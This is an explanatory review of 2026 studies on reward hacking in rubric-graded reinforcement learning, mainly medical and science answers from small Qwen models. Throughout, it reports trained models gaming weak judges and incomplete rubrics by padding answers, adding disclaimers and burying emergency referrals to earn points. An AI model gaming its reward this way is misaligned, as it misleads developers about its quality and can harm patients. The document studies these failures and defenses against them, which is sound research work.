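In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a training data supplier, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large automatically generated collection. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt and went through the prompts five times.

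Each training was run twice, changing only the judge from a weak one, GPT-4o mini, to a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

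Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 prompts it had not trained on. They took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Share of new credits that the panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

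The 65% applies only to new credits, so it doesn't mean most of the model's points were false. Part of the rise may also have come from real progress running out, which would make the judge's mistakes a larger share of the new credits. But the answers did later get worse by an outside measure. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Two larger Qwen models trained with the weak judge showed the same rise in false credits.

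Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. In others, the judge credited a claim the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea instead of the one the criterion named.

Some of the strong judge's apparent mistakes may be errors by the panel. When medical experts marked a separate set of answers, the strong judge matched them about as well as the panel members did. Its macro F1 was 0.80, only slightly above the weak judge's 0.76.

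### Good marking of an incomplete rubric

The second result separates the rubric's faults from the judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after rubric training with the strong judge. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Since the same models judged both times, marking errors by the training judge can't explain the reversal.

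Without rubrics, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, such as a symptom, a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding something, such as false or invented statements. Whoever writes a rubric can list facts that an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. Adding a paragraph may therefore gain points and seldom loses any.

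During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. By weight, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

A further test suggests how much of a rubric score depends on guessing the rubric's criteria. When the untrained model saw the medical rubrics before answering, it received 75% of the reward, as graded by the panel. Without them it received 25%, and training with the weak judge raised this to 38% at most. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when it knew what they were.

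Rubric training can make answers shorter or longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it cut the average health answer from 683 to 364 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the paper warns that short answers can also exploit a rubric. *QUBRIC* (2026) found the more familiar increase in length. Answers grew 56% longer, and the share of "must not" criteria they met fell by 30 percentage points. Rewriting the questions together with the rubrics kept answers about a quarter as long as those, though they also grew during training.

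### How far to trust judges without a rubric

Judges without a rubric have biases too, usually towards long answers, but the instructions here favoured shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also measured the number of errors, not their frequency. An answer with one or two minor errors got a 5, and one with three or four got a 3. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would therefore score lower.

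That may be most of what happened. As the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the share that were incorrect hardly changed. The lower rating is defensible because a patient who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements, but it doesn't show that the model had become less knowledgeable.

No doctor compared the answers, but all three judges preferred the untrained model, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench conversations, where the untrained model won about 57% of the prompts with a clear winner.

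*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) also compared models before and after rubric training without showing judges the rubrics, and its results show how much can depend on the judge. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek seems to have given completeness more weight than brevity. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, since a student and a busy specialist might disagree in the same way.

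Researchers can detect reward hacking without a trusted judge by planting known biases in the training judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Because they knew what the judge wrongly favoured, they could see when the model began to exploit its biases. This method is useful for studying how the exploitation develops, but it can't identify the biases an ordinary judge already has.

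### Five points up, twenty-eight down

The main experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored answers on two sets of physician-written criteria instead of an overall preference. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub and tested it on HealthBench. The paper's coverage score, which uses the criteria written for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, which uses the general criteria from HealthBench Consensus, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

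The trained model answered the test message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying an emergency referral in a long answer. Replies became four times as long on average. Under OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench, the penalty for that increase would be many times larger than the five-point gain.

The fall itself is more certain than its size, which was 28 points with DeepSeek as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other, and no physician graded these replies. The result also varied by subject. On a separate set of four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

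### When minor criteria outvote a major one

The study attributes the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France, with a rubric that gives equal weight to the right city, a heading, a friendly closing and so on. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing then scores higher than a plain "Paris". In a medical rubric with 30 criteria, a model can likewise make up for missing an emergency with easy points elsewhere.

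Before any training, the clinical researchers checked for this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording an answer.

They then trained the model with different rewards. Each result is an average over three training runs:

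| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Added up, with one extra criterion for relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
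| One overall mark after reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, failure conditions and the extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up their scores was part of the cause. The data doesn't seem to have caused the loss, because a model trained to imitate sample answers from RubricHub scored 66.3 for appropriateness.

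The evidence that length wasn't a cause is less convincing. The shortened replies were 42% shorter than the other trained model's but still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so they may also have been too long.

The table also supports the explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed missing criteria. Adding one criterion, which checks that the reply answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user, helped nearly as much as grouping did. Some of this gain was to be expected, because the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Even with both changes, appropriateness stayed 11 points below the untrained model's.

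### Dropping criteria at random

If a model exploits a criterion because it earns points at every training step, developers can count that criterion only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored a random part of each rubric at every step. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stayed fair. GPT-4o mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked progress on prompts outside the training data.

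| Qwen3-8B, scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best score in training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, full rubrics | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, full rubrics | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. It gained at most 7 points on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions (the result shown here), and at most 3 points on HealthBench Hard, with a smaller model. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Dropping near-duplicate criteria as a group added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most of these comparisons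 used one training run per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The table also suggests a simpler remedy, stopping training at the peak. On ResearchQA, the best score with full rubrics was 10 points above the late average with dropout. Developers can't find the peak from the training judge's score, because that score keeps rising. They could pay for a stronger judge to score the model at intervals, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the answers' probability fell when the rubric was removed. In all four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

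### Repairing the rubric first

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes answers that meet every criterion but fail the task. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says Paris is in Asia. If a judge that hasn't seen the rubric confirms a serious fault, the model revises the rubric to catch it, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

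The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. They had barely more criteria than the drafts, so the gain came from better wording and a better choice of criteria. The researchers then trained three small models using rubrics for 2,000 user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style. On HealthBench Hard, which was not used in training, Qwen3-4B improved from 35.3 to 37.9, compared with 37.2 for the best alternative.

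Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They measured how good the finished models were, and a better rubric could improve a model without being harder to exploit. The attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer were also the same language model in different roles, so all three could miss the same fault.

### Criteria that can veto a score

Some training rewards include a veto that works like FrontierCode's blockers, so easy points can't make up for a serious fault. In *CARE* (2026), the criteria with a veto describe tricks that an answer must avoid. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) is less drastic and adjusts the credit for a criterion according to the other criteria it depends on.

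The clinical study measured a milder veto, which cancels the points for one group of criteria instead of the whole score. For a case about a car-accident victim with neck and abdominal pain, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency is worth 59 of 233 points, and a reply that presents the case as non-urgent loses all 59.

These failure conditions changed the incentive as intended. Recommending a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, whereas it had no penalty when the criteria were added up. But after training, appropriateness was 36.8 with the conditions and 34.5 without them, a difference that could be chance given how much the runs varied. Most of the improvement came from no longer scoring each criterion separately.

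A veto can also reject good answers. The emergency group fails if the reply doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, so a reply that sends them straight to hospital could lose all 59 points over that one omission. Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric has ten vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each one 2% of the time, independently, about 18% of good answers get zero. The clinical researchers found that partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring (36.3 against 36.8), so developers can group criteria without failing a whole group over one omission.
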